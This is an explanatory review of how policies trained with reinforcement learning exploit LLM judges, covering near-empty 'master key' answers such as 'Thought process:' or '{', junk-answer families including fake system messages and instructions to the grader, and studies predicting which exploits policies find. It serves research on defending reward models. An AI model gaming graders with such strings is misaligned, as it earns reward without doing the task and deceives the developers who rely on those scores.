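# How trained language models exploit reward models that explain their verdicts

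## How a judge's written verdict becomes a training reward

Developers often train large language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A program can provide the score when it can check the work, as unit tests do for code. No such program exists for essays, medical advice or most conversation, so developers can use a second language model to score those. The model in training is the policy, and the model that grades it is the judge. A judge is a generative reward model if it produces its grade by generating text and that grade serves as the training reward. Many judges first write a rationale, which explains what is right or wrong with the response, and then give a verdict, which can be a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two responses.

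A policy can learn to get good verdicts without doing the task well. This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward without improving what the developer meant the reward to measure.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The older kind of reward model writes nothing. Its makers take a language model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and train it on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training loss:

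−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, r the model's score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The model outputs only a score, with no explanation of how it was reached.

Generative reward models in their current form go back to *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which trained judges to grade by ordinary next-word prediction. In one of its examples, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10 a month, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper together. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A scalar reward model gave this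 solution 0.999 out of 1.

The generative judge's prompt contained the problem, the solution and the instruction "Let's verify step by step." The judge went through the solution line by line, marked the third step "(Incorrect)", calculated the bundle's price as 20 dollars less 20%, and ended with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)? No". The last word is the verdict, and everything before it is the rationale. To get a finer score than yes or no, Zhang and colleagues took the probability that the judge assigned to "Yes" at that final position and averaged it over 32 separately sampled rationales. The wrong solution scored 0.0015.

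A judge of this kind is attractive because it can draw on whatever reasoning ability the underlying model has and use more computation on hard cases. When Zhang and colleagues used one to pick the best of several solutions to grade-school math problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. But they were choosing among finished answers, which is an easier test than using the judge as a training reward because no policy was adapting to the judge.

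### What the judge sees and how its verdict becomes a number

In reference-based judging, the judge's prompt includes a known correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the judge reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, then outputs YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. A judge can accept "0.75" when the reference answer is "3/4", whereas a string-matching program would reject it. The important error is the false positive, and a judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong or empty responses that it accepts. Zhao and colleagues found that many judges answer YES even to near-empty responses. The judge doesn't have to write a rationale. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extended reference-based judging to subjects beyond mathematics, trained the judges without rationales,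 and used the judge's confidence as the reward.

Reference-free judging leaves the correct answer out, so the judge has to find any error on its own. The Netflix judge worked this way.

Where quality comes in degrees, the judge can give a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges rate each response from 0 to 9, some after written reasoning and some with the score alone. The reward was the expected score, not the printed digit:

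s = Σₓ x · p(x)

where x runs over the possible scores and p(x) is the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that puts probability 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8 pays out 7.1. Two responses that would both print as a 7 can therefore earn different rewards, and a policy can profit from nudging the judge's probabilities without ever changing the digit. Cruder readings are also in use. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, extracts a score from 1 to 10 by pattern matching and assigns a 5 if three attempts produce nothing readable.

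A pairwise judge compares two responses, and its prompt can be very short. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a template for choosing the better of two summaries that includes the line "You do not need to explain the reason." That judge outputs only a verdict. The pairwise judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer StepFun, reasons first, then outputs its confidence that a response beats a fixed comparison response. The developers convert this confidence into a win rate and use it as the reward.

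The remaining set-up is rubric grading. A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria that the judge checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where cₖ is a criterion, wₖ its weight, and s the judge's score for response y on that criterion. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge reads the question, the response and a single criterion, and answers yes, part or no. Some rubrics also contain negative criteria, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls pitfalls. Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug gives weight 5 to stating the correct maximum dose, 2 to naming a dangerous interaction, and −3 to telling the reader to skip the doctor. A response that gets the dose right, half covers the interaction and avoids the pitfall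 earns 5 + 1 − 0 = 6, if "part" counts as half.

### Use in current model training

Several developers describe using such judges in their main training runs. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt for general tasks. The report's account of that stage does not mention a rationale. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer uses scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself acts as the judge, using rubrics and its own reasoning. DeepSeek trains it with reinforcement learning both to judge and to answer. According to the report, this arrangement gives robust scores and needs only a small set of human annotations, while a scalar model needs many.

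StepFun seems to have similar motives. Besides the pairwise judge for open-ended responses, it uses a rubric judge for written research reports and model-based judges to check science and engineering answers. In an internal comparison, these answer-checking judges beat a rule-based math checker by an average of 2.0%.

Judges that reason take a lot of compute to run. Liu and colleagues reserved four machines with eight processors each for the judge, as many as they used to train the policy.

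### From rewards to a changed policy

Most training runs in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024.

1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues used eight.
2. The judge grades each response, and each verdict becomes a number.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, which gives the response's advantage.
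4. The algorithm updates the policy so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in a response with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from any token, and some developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The advantage of response i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

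where r is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the mean but skips the division.

GRPO reinforces an accepted response more strongly when fewer responses in its group are accepted, even if the judge accepted it by mistake. If the policy writes eight responses to a problem it cannot solve and the judge rejects them all, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted response gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. That single mistake pushes the policy strongly toward whatever the accepted response contained. If the judge had accepted seven of the eight, each of the seven would have received an advantage of only about 0.4.

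### When the reward rises and quality falls

Evidence that this kind of pressure can backfire predates generative judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it with scalar reward models, which write no rationale. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies against the smaller models. The large model served as what later work calls a gold check, a trusted measure of quality that the policy never sees and that gives no reward.

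The reward from the small model, the proxy, kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, peaked, and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). At e times that distance, about 2.7 times, the formula returns the policy to the quality it started with. Larger proxy models delayed the decline. A penalty on drifting from the starting model only worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

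*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stretch in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. This also happens with generative judges. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained on judges that output only a score earned increasing rewards from those judges, while a stronger judge, held out of training as the gold standard, gave them lower scores. Overoptimization can also occur with judges that reason. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a policy whose judge had been trained and reasoned before each verdict. The policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained on the same judge model without the extra training had a rating of 542.

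Testing a judge before training does not reliably show whether a policy will exploit it. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative judges whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three standard benchmarks. Reward rose steadily for the policy trained with each judge, but one policy's quality collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. Benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, so they do not test the judge on the new responses a policy produces during training, which are selected for high reward.

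### Only the verdict earns reward

In the standard training loop, the judge writes a rationale z and a verdict v, but the reward is a function of v alone, such as 1 for yes, an expected score, or a weighted sum over criteria. A judge that writes three paragraphs of invented praise and then "Yes" therefore gives the same reward of 1 as a judge that checks every line before answering "Yes". Requiring an explanation does not by itself keep the policy honest, because nobody in the loop checks whether the explanation is sound. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric grading, the judge can explain its decision on each criterion, but only the scores serve as reward.

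The rationale still affects the verdict, because in Zhang and colleagues' formula the probability of "Yes" depends on the rationale before it. A response that causes errors in the rationale can therefore cause a wrong verdict. The policy doesn't need to read the rationale to find such a response. It samples a group of responses, and the update makes the contents of those that score above the group's average more common. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether writing a rationale makes a judge harder to exploit.

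The judge's own training often has the same gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) rewards the judge for well-formed output and for correct entries in the fields a program can check, but does not supervise its free-form reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while training a judge of mathematical proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The judge wrote an analysis listing a proof's flaws and then gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on the format and on how close the score was to a human expert's. For a flawed proof, the judge could invent flaws, give the right score, and still receive full reward.

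Their remedy was a second judge that checks whether the flaws named in the analysis exist and justify the score. When its grade was added as a factor in the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the second judge itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The scores alone had not revealed the problem. StepFun similarly uses a model that cuts the judge's training reward when a correct preference rests on faulty logic. In internal tests, judges trained this way beat the plain version by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

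Both checks apply during the judge's training. Shao and colleagues then trained a policy to write proofs, with a reward that combined the judge's score for the proof and a grade for the policy's own written assessment of that proof. The reward formula did not use the judge's rationale for its score.

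## Near-empty answers that judges mark as correct

Zhao and colleagues discovered this flaw when one of their training runs went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions, using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a reference-based judge. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often only a generic opener such as "Solution", and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

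After the run, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

The run used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with four responses per question and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty did not prevent the collapse. This exploit is probably easy to find, since many ordinary solutions begin with such an opener and the policy only has to stop writing sooner.

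Zhao and colleagues call a near-empty answer like this a "master key" because the same few characters get a YES from a judge on many different questions. They published the finding in July 2025 and revised it that September. They also tested how many other judges had the same weakness.

### Ten keys, five benchmarks

The researchers chose ten master keys. Four contain no words: a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. Three are English openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The last three are counterparts of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each key as the entire response to every question in five benchmarks, which total about 18,000 questions. Three benchmarks are mathematical: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (harder competition problems) and AIME (problems from a selective American contest). The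 other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover many academic subjects. No key contains an answer, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

All the general-purpose judges received the same reference-based prompt. It allowed only YES or NO as output, so these judges wrote no rationale. It also included an explicit instruction to answer NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, which a judge violates by answering YES to a comma.

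The specialized judges, trained for grading, used their own prompts. General-Verifier is prompted to reason step by step before deciding. Omni-Judge gives its verdict before its justification, so the justification cannot affect the verdict. The table gives false-positive rates in percent. The last two columns cover all ten keys and all five benchmarks.

| Judge | Output | "Thought process:" on GSM8K | on MATH | on AIME | Average, all keys | Highest single rate |
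|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | verdict only | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | verdict only | 86.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | verdict only | 14.7 | 24.2 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | verdict only | 21.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | verdict only, after hidden reasoning | 34.0 | 10.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | verdict only | 2.6 | 23.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
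| General-Verifier | rationale, then verdict | 37.9 | 55.2 | 87.0 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Omni-Judge | verdict, then justification | 7.7 | 38.6 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 54.1 |

For training, the highest acceptance rate matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one near-empty answer that works. General-Verifier's rates varied widely from one such answer to another. On MATH it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of questions but a period on only 1.3%. On AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. Testing it with only a period on MATH and "Solution" on AIME would have missed the weakness.

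Repeated errors like these also seem to do more damage than random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives could make training collapse and random ones did not. The damage depended more on the pattern of the errors than on their overall rate. This is probably because a master key earns the same reward for the same text on question after question, so the policy can learn it. If a judge wrongly accepts a different bad answer each time, the rewarded responses have little in common for the policy to learn.

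Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal this weakness. On VerifyBench, a public test of reference-based judges, Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% and Llama 3 70B scored 92.5%. These tests consist mostly of real attempts at an answer, which both judges grade well.

The specialized multi-subject judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, which outputs only YES or NO, did much better, accepting the keys 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% at worst. It did so even though its training labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted them 66.8% of the time, probably because the training data contained real attempts, so the larger model's weakness rarely affected the labels. Zhao and colleagues then trained their own judges on empty openers labeled as wrong, which brought the rates close to zero.

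### Larger judges are not safer

Zhao and colleagues found that the false-positive rate didn't fall steadily as judges got larger. They tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all limited to answering YES or NO. The rate was lowest for the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was similar on all five benchmarks.

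The smallest model accepted few master keys, but it agreed little with GPT-4o on ordinary responses. Its Cohen's kappa was only 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A judge that rejects nearly everything will accept few master keys, but it gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. The 14-billion-parameter model had a kappa of 0.92 and the 72-billion-parameter model 0.89, so the mid-sized judges were about as good at ordinary grading as the largest and accepted far fewer master keys.

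### Blocking known keys is not enough

A developer could filter out the ten known keys. To see whether there were others, Zhao and colleagues collected about 1.5 million words and short sentences from a simplified Wikipedia, math solutions, written-out model reasoning and a dictionary database. They used a small language model to convert each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each of the three English keys, they found the five entries with the closest embeddings, picked two at random and tested them on GPT-4o, which again could answer only YES or NO.

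All six near-empty answers fooled GPT-4o some of the time. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K questions and "mental process" on 16.1%. Small changes in wording had large effects. GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" on 36.6% of the same questions but "The solution" on only 7.6%. Since six randomly picked answers all worked to some degree, there are probably very many that would, and a list of banned strings would miss most of them. A policy in training can also produce variants on its own, as the collapsed policy did with "Sure, let's break this down step by step."

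### Why a judge would accept an empty answer

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues tentatively explain the effect of model size. They suggest that the smallest model compares strings literally and outputs NO whenever they differ. Models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters detect loose similarities in meaning but can't check details, so they output YES too often. Models of 7 to 14 billion can compare answers properly. The largest models, on this account, solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the policy's response. Since the reference answer is normally correct, the verdict is YES whatever the policy wrote.

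The idea came from watching Claude 4, which sometimes solved the problem instead of comparing two answers as instructed. Zhao and colleagues rarely saw other models do this.

They also had a partial test. A judge can't solve a question that it hasn't seen, so they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer. The output was still only YES or NO. These are the average false-positive rates over the ten keys, in percent:

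| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

This is strong evidence that including the question causes most of the false positives in mathematics, because the comparison was otherwise the same in both prompts. It is weaker evidence that the judge solves the problem. A judge could also detect that the reference answer looks reasonable for the question without solving the problem. That explanation seems to fit better with a prompt that leaves no room for written work, especially on AIME problems, which take most people pages to solve.

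Some of the numbers don't fit the hypothesis well. Under the hypothesis, the 7-billion-parameter judge compares answers carefully, yet it also improved a great deal without the question. On NaturalReasoning, the large judge still accepted half of the empty responses without a question to solve, so something else must be going wrong there.

The benchmarks' difficulty also gives mixed evidence. If judges were solving the questions, master keys should work best on questions the judge can solve. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o did accept the keys more often on the grade-school problems of GSM8K than on AIME (21.5% against 3.6% for GPT-4o). But Claude 4, the model that gave rise to the hypothesis, accepted them less often on GSM8K (4.7%) than on AIME (28.2%). Llama 3 8B, which can solve few AIME problems, accepted them about equally often on both.

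Later work supports the part of the explanation that says judges rely on their own knowledge even when the prompt contains a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly against the reference supplied. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, Qwen2.5-72B's grading accuracy fell from 92.7% to 35.1%, and GPT-4o's from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed. Larger models did not generally do better, and asking the judges to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

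However, in most of the errors that Lee and colleagues found, the judges rejected responses that matched the altered reference, rather than accepting empty ones. Their experiment shows that judges rely on their own beliefs, but not that this is why master keys work.

It's also unclear how much newer models still rely on their own knowledge when grading. GPT-5's accuracy in the same test fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. But *Task Matters* (2025) found GPT-4o relying on its own knowledge in a small set of hand-checked gradings, and warns that the risk may persist in GPT-5.2.

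Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out when a judge grades mathematics. They are more cautious about other subjects, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The question can matter even in mathematics, because 45° and π/4 are the same answer if the question asks for an angle.

### Thirteen families of junk answers

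Two months before Zhao and colleagues published, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported similar failures in judges of mathematical answers. These judges also had the reference answer, but most of them wrote out their reasoning before the verdict.

Huang and colleagues compiled 13 families of hacking patterns and tested each on 471 problems. Some, such as a lone "{" or "*" or a string of 1,000 random characters, are as empty as master keys. Others only assert that the answer is right, by repeating "correct" twenty times, claiming authority ("As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct") or promising a proof without giving one. The rest include fake system messages, instructions to the grader, and verdicts disguised in HTML, LaTeX, foreign languages or look-alike letters.

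Judges specialized in mathematics did worse than general ones of the same size. Averaged over the 13 families, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 22.8% of the near-empty answers, while the general Qwen2.5-7B accepted 3.7%. At 72 billion parameters, the rates were 12.0% and 1.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worst, accepting empty symbols 44.4% of the time and the promise of a proof 77.9% of the time.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols on only 0.4% of problems, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a comma on 77.3% of MATH questions. The prompts probably explain most of this difference. Huang and colleagues withheld the question from judges without special training, let them reason, and told them to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt, the model accepted the comma on only 1.7% of MATH questions.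 But the small math judges accepted many junk answers without seeing the question, so leaving it out does not protect every judge.

### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues also trained policies against some of these judges, using a two-stage reward. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the judge saw only the answers that the program had rejected. The judge could then accept correct answers in unusual formats, but it also received every junk answer.

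The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a judge, to grade answers. They had the model write several judgments for each answer, kept those whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. On the difficult answers that the rule-based program had rejected, the judge's acceptances were right 73% of the time after training, up from 68%, and it recognized 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%.

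Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy with GRPO. To detect exploitation, they had GPT-4o regrade a sample of responses at each checkpoint, which gave a gold score to compare with the reward. With the original judge, the two stayed close, and the policy's best average on six math benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rule-based program alone. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward surged after about 450 steps while the gold score fell steeply and training collapsed. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged only 55.6%.

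The same thing happened on two other datasets. On a second set of math problems, reward and gold score diverged at around step 400. On general science questions they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's best score on a graduate-level science test was 35.9%, below the 36.4% it had before training.

GPT-4o often accepted master keys in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, which makes it an awkward choice of gold check. But any such mistakes would have raised the gold score and hidden some of the exploitation, so the true gap may have been larger than the measured one.

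Two of the emptiest patterns the policy found were a single character, such as "{", and a long string of gibberish. The judge's rationales show what went wrong. One problem asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's whole answer was "{". In its rationale, the judge treated this as {0.3}, filling in the number from the reference, and accepted it on the grounds that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. In another case, the judge copied part of the gibberish into its rationale, broke off, and declared it equivalent to 2039191 without comparing the two.

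Fine-tuning raised the judge's average acceptance of junk from 12.3% to 18.8% across the 13 families. The original judge still accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, against 29.5% for the fine-tuned one, and accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one did. Yet the policy never exploited the original judge, so what each judge accepted did not predict which would fail in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit it. The two judges also differed in that only the fine-tuned one saw the question, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could make a judge easier to fool.

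Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify, a family of judges trained to output a verdict without a rationale. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4% of the junk answers on average. In a full training run, its reward never differed from the gold score by more than 0.004, and the policy's AIME score peaked in the final steps. The lack of a rationale can't fully explain these results, since Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B also wrote none when Zhao and colleagues tested them, and both accepted master keys most of the time. xVerify's training probably matters more.

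### Newer judges

Nearly all the judges described so far date from 2024 and 2025, and several were small even for that time. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tried the same ten master keys in *AdvJudge-Zero* on a slightly later group that included Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 models, all of which answered Yes or No without a rationale. They counted a question as broken if any of the ten keys worked on it, so their rates are higher than those for single keys. On GSM8K, at least one key worked on more than 92% of questions for each of the six general-purpose judges. On AIME, the figure ranged from 33% for Llama 3.3 70B to 87% for Qwen3-4B.

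Some of their results contradict the earlier ones. They found no MATH question on which any of the ten keys fooled General-Verifier, although Zhao and colleagues had found that the same judge accepted a blank space on two thirds of those questions. The two studies must have used different prompts or read the verdict differently. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the judge's prompt and settings as well as the judge itself, so a developer can't safely copy one from a published table.

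Li and colleagues also reproduced the original failure. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters on MATH problems ten times, using Qwen3-30B as a verdict-only judge. Five of the ten runs collapsed, which they defined as producing at least 200 false positives in 8,000 responses. On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed. Across both datasets, 88% of the false positives were completely empty responses. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse.

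With General-Verifier as the judge instead, all five runs collapsed, even though the ten keys had hardly fooled it. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge made up the missing answer and approved it, much as the judge in the earlier study had read a lone bracket as the answer 0.3.

The most recent models appear harder to fool with these particular strings. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), an audit of seven judges described in the next section, found that Qwen3.6-35B accepts essentially only "{". In a side test, Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems.

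## Which flaws a policy finds, and how fast

A judge that accepts "{" as a correct answer does no damage if the policy never writes "{". Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the policy produces, so the policy must first write an exploit by chance, and the judge must accept it, before training can make it more common. A judge's false-positive rate doesn't measure how often the policy writes the exploit. Lyu and colleagues measured both how often the judge accepted each exploit and how often the policy wrote it before training, to see whether they could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first.

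### Exposure

Suppose a policy writes N responses per training step, a share p of them follow some pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability FPR. The pattern then earns, on average,

E = N · p · FPR

rewarded responses per step. Lyu and colleagues call this the pattern's exposure, and they call p its propensity. They estimate p by sampling from the starting policy, and FPR by submitting the pattern to the judge on 471 problems.

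In this example with invented numbers, a policy writes 256 responses per step. It writes a bare "{" in 2% of them, and the judge accepts "{" half the time, so "{" earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 rewards per step. The policy writes only "Thought process:" in 0.4% of its responses, and the judge accepts that 90% of the time, so it earns 0.92 rewards per step. If an exploit needs about 300 rewards to take hold and the rates stay constant, "{" takes hold around step 117 and "Thought process:" around step 326. A developer who tested only the judge would have worried more about "Thought process:", because the judge accepts it more often.

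In practice the rates rise, because each reward makes the pattern more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze an idealized version of this training with a fixed verifier. They show that, other things being equal, training pushes the model harder toward wrong responses as these make up a larger share of the accepted ones.

### Fourteen planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with integer answers. They looked for 14 patterns: the 13 families of junk answers compiled by Huang and colleagues, plus bare openers such as "Thought process:". The policy almost never wrote these on its own, with only 19 cases in 174,760 responses.

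So they planted the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the percentages, so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This let them test the same flaw in the same judge with three different initial propensities to produce the pattern.

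All seven judges saw the reference answer. Two small judges based on DeepSeek-R1 reasoned before each verdict, and xVerify output only a verdict. The other four could write a rationale, but their prompts did not require one. Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 GRPO steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem. A rule-based program served as the gold check. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted responses showing it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

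Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest FPR in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

FPR is much better at predicting whether a pattern takes hold at all, which is an easier question. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher FPR in 93.7%. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide, since ranking judges from least to most accurate gave the right order only 37.9% of the time. The 12 out of 12 result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because those runs began from only three starting policies.

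These results largely explain why the policy trained by Huang and colleagues exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the model it was fine-tuned from, although both accepted many junk answers. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Averages over families of junk answers had hidden this difference. The rate for a single string could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

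Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. Patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The fitted curve for the first exploit in each run is

t ≈ 281 / E^1.03

where t is the training step. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. That isn't necessarily a safe level, since a longer run might have given slower exploits time to develop.

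### Predictions recorded before training

The main runs were artificial in that exploit strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more in which they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure had either the lower FPR or the lower propensity, and recorded their predictions in advance. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B for the pair with "{" and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for the others. In the table, "claimed authority" is a bare statement that the answer is correct according to the writer's advanced algorithms, and "promised proof" is a claim that theorems prove it.

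| First exploited pattern | Propensity, FPR | Exposure | Other planted pattern | Propensity, FPR | Exposure | Predicted step | Actual step | Other pattern takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | 2.1%, 61% | 3.33 | Promised proof | 0.6%, 90% | 1.35 | 82 | 60 | never |
| Claimed authority | 2.2%, 61% | 3.37 | Promised proof | 0.4%, 90% | 0.89 | 81 | 50 | step 70 |
| "{" | 2.5%, 69% | 4.33 | "Thought process:" | 0.7%, 86% | 1.46 | 62 | 40 | step 50 |
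| "{" | 2.6%, 69% | 4.55 | "Thought process:" | 0.6%, 86% | 1.24 | 59 | 40 | step 170 |
| Promised proof | 1.4%, 90% | 3.23 | Fake system notice | 1.9%, 30% | 1.43 | 84 | 60 | never |
| Promised proof | 1.6%, 90% | 3.66 | Fake system notice | 2.0%, 30% | 1.55 | 74 | 50 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure appeared first all six times, within the predicted range of steps. But every exploit appeared about a third earlier than the central prediction, so the timing formula seems less reliable than the ranking.

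Lyu and colleagues repeated four earlier runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. The remaining pattern with the highest exposure came first in three of them, while the one with the highest FPR came first in none. In the other run, they had predicted that the policy would exploit the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge was already accepting 26% of the starting policy's responses, so the notice did barely better than an average response. The policy instead exploited a pattern with slightly lower exposure but a higher FPR.

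### Why a later exploit can replace the first

In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. GRPO causes this by comparing each response with its group. Early in training, most responses in a group are ordinary attempts, and the judge accepts few of those on hard problems. Either "{" or "Thought process:" therefore beats the average, and the one that appears more often spreads first.

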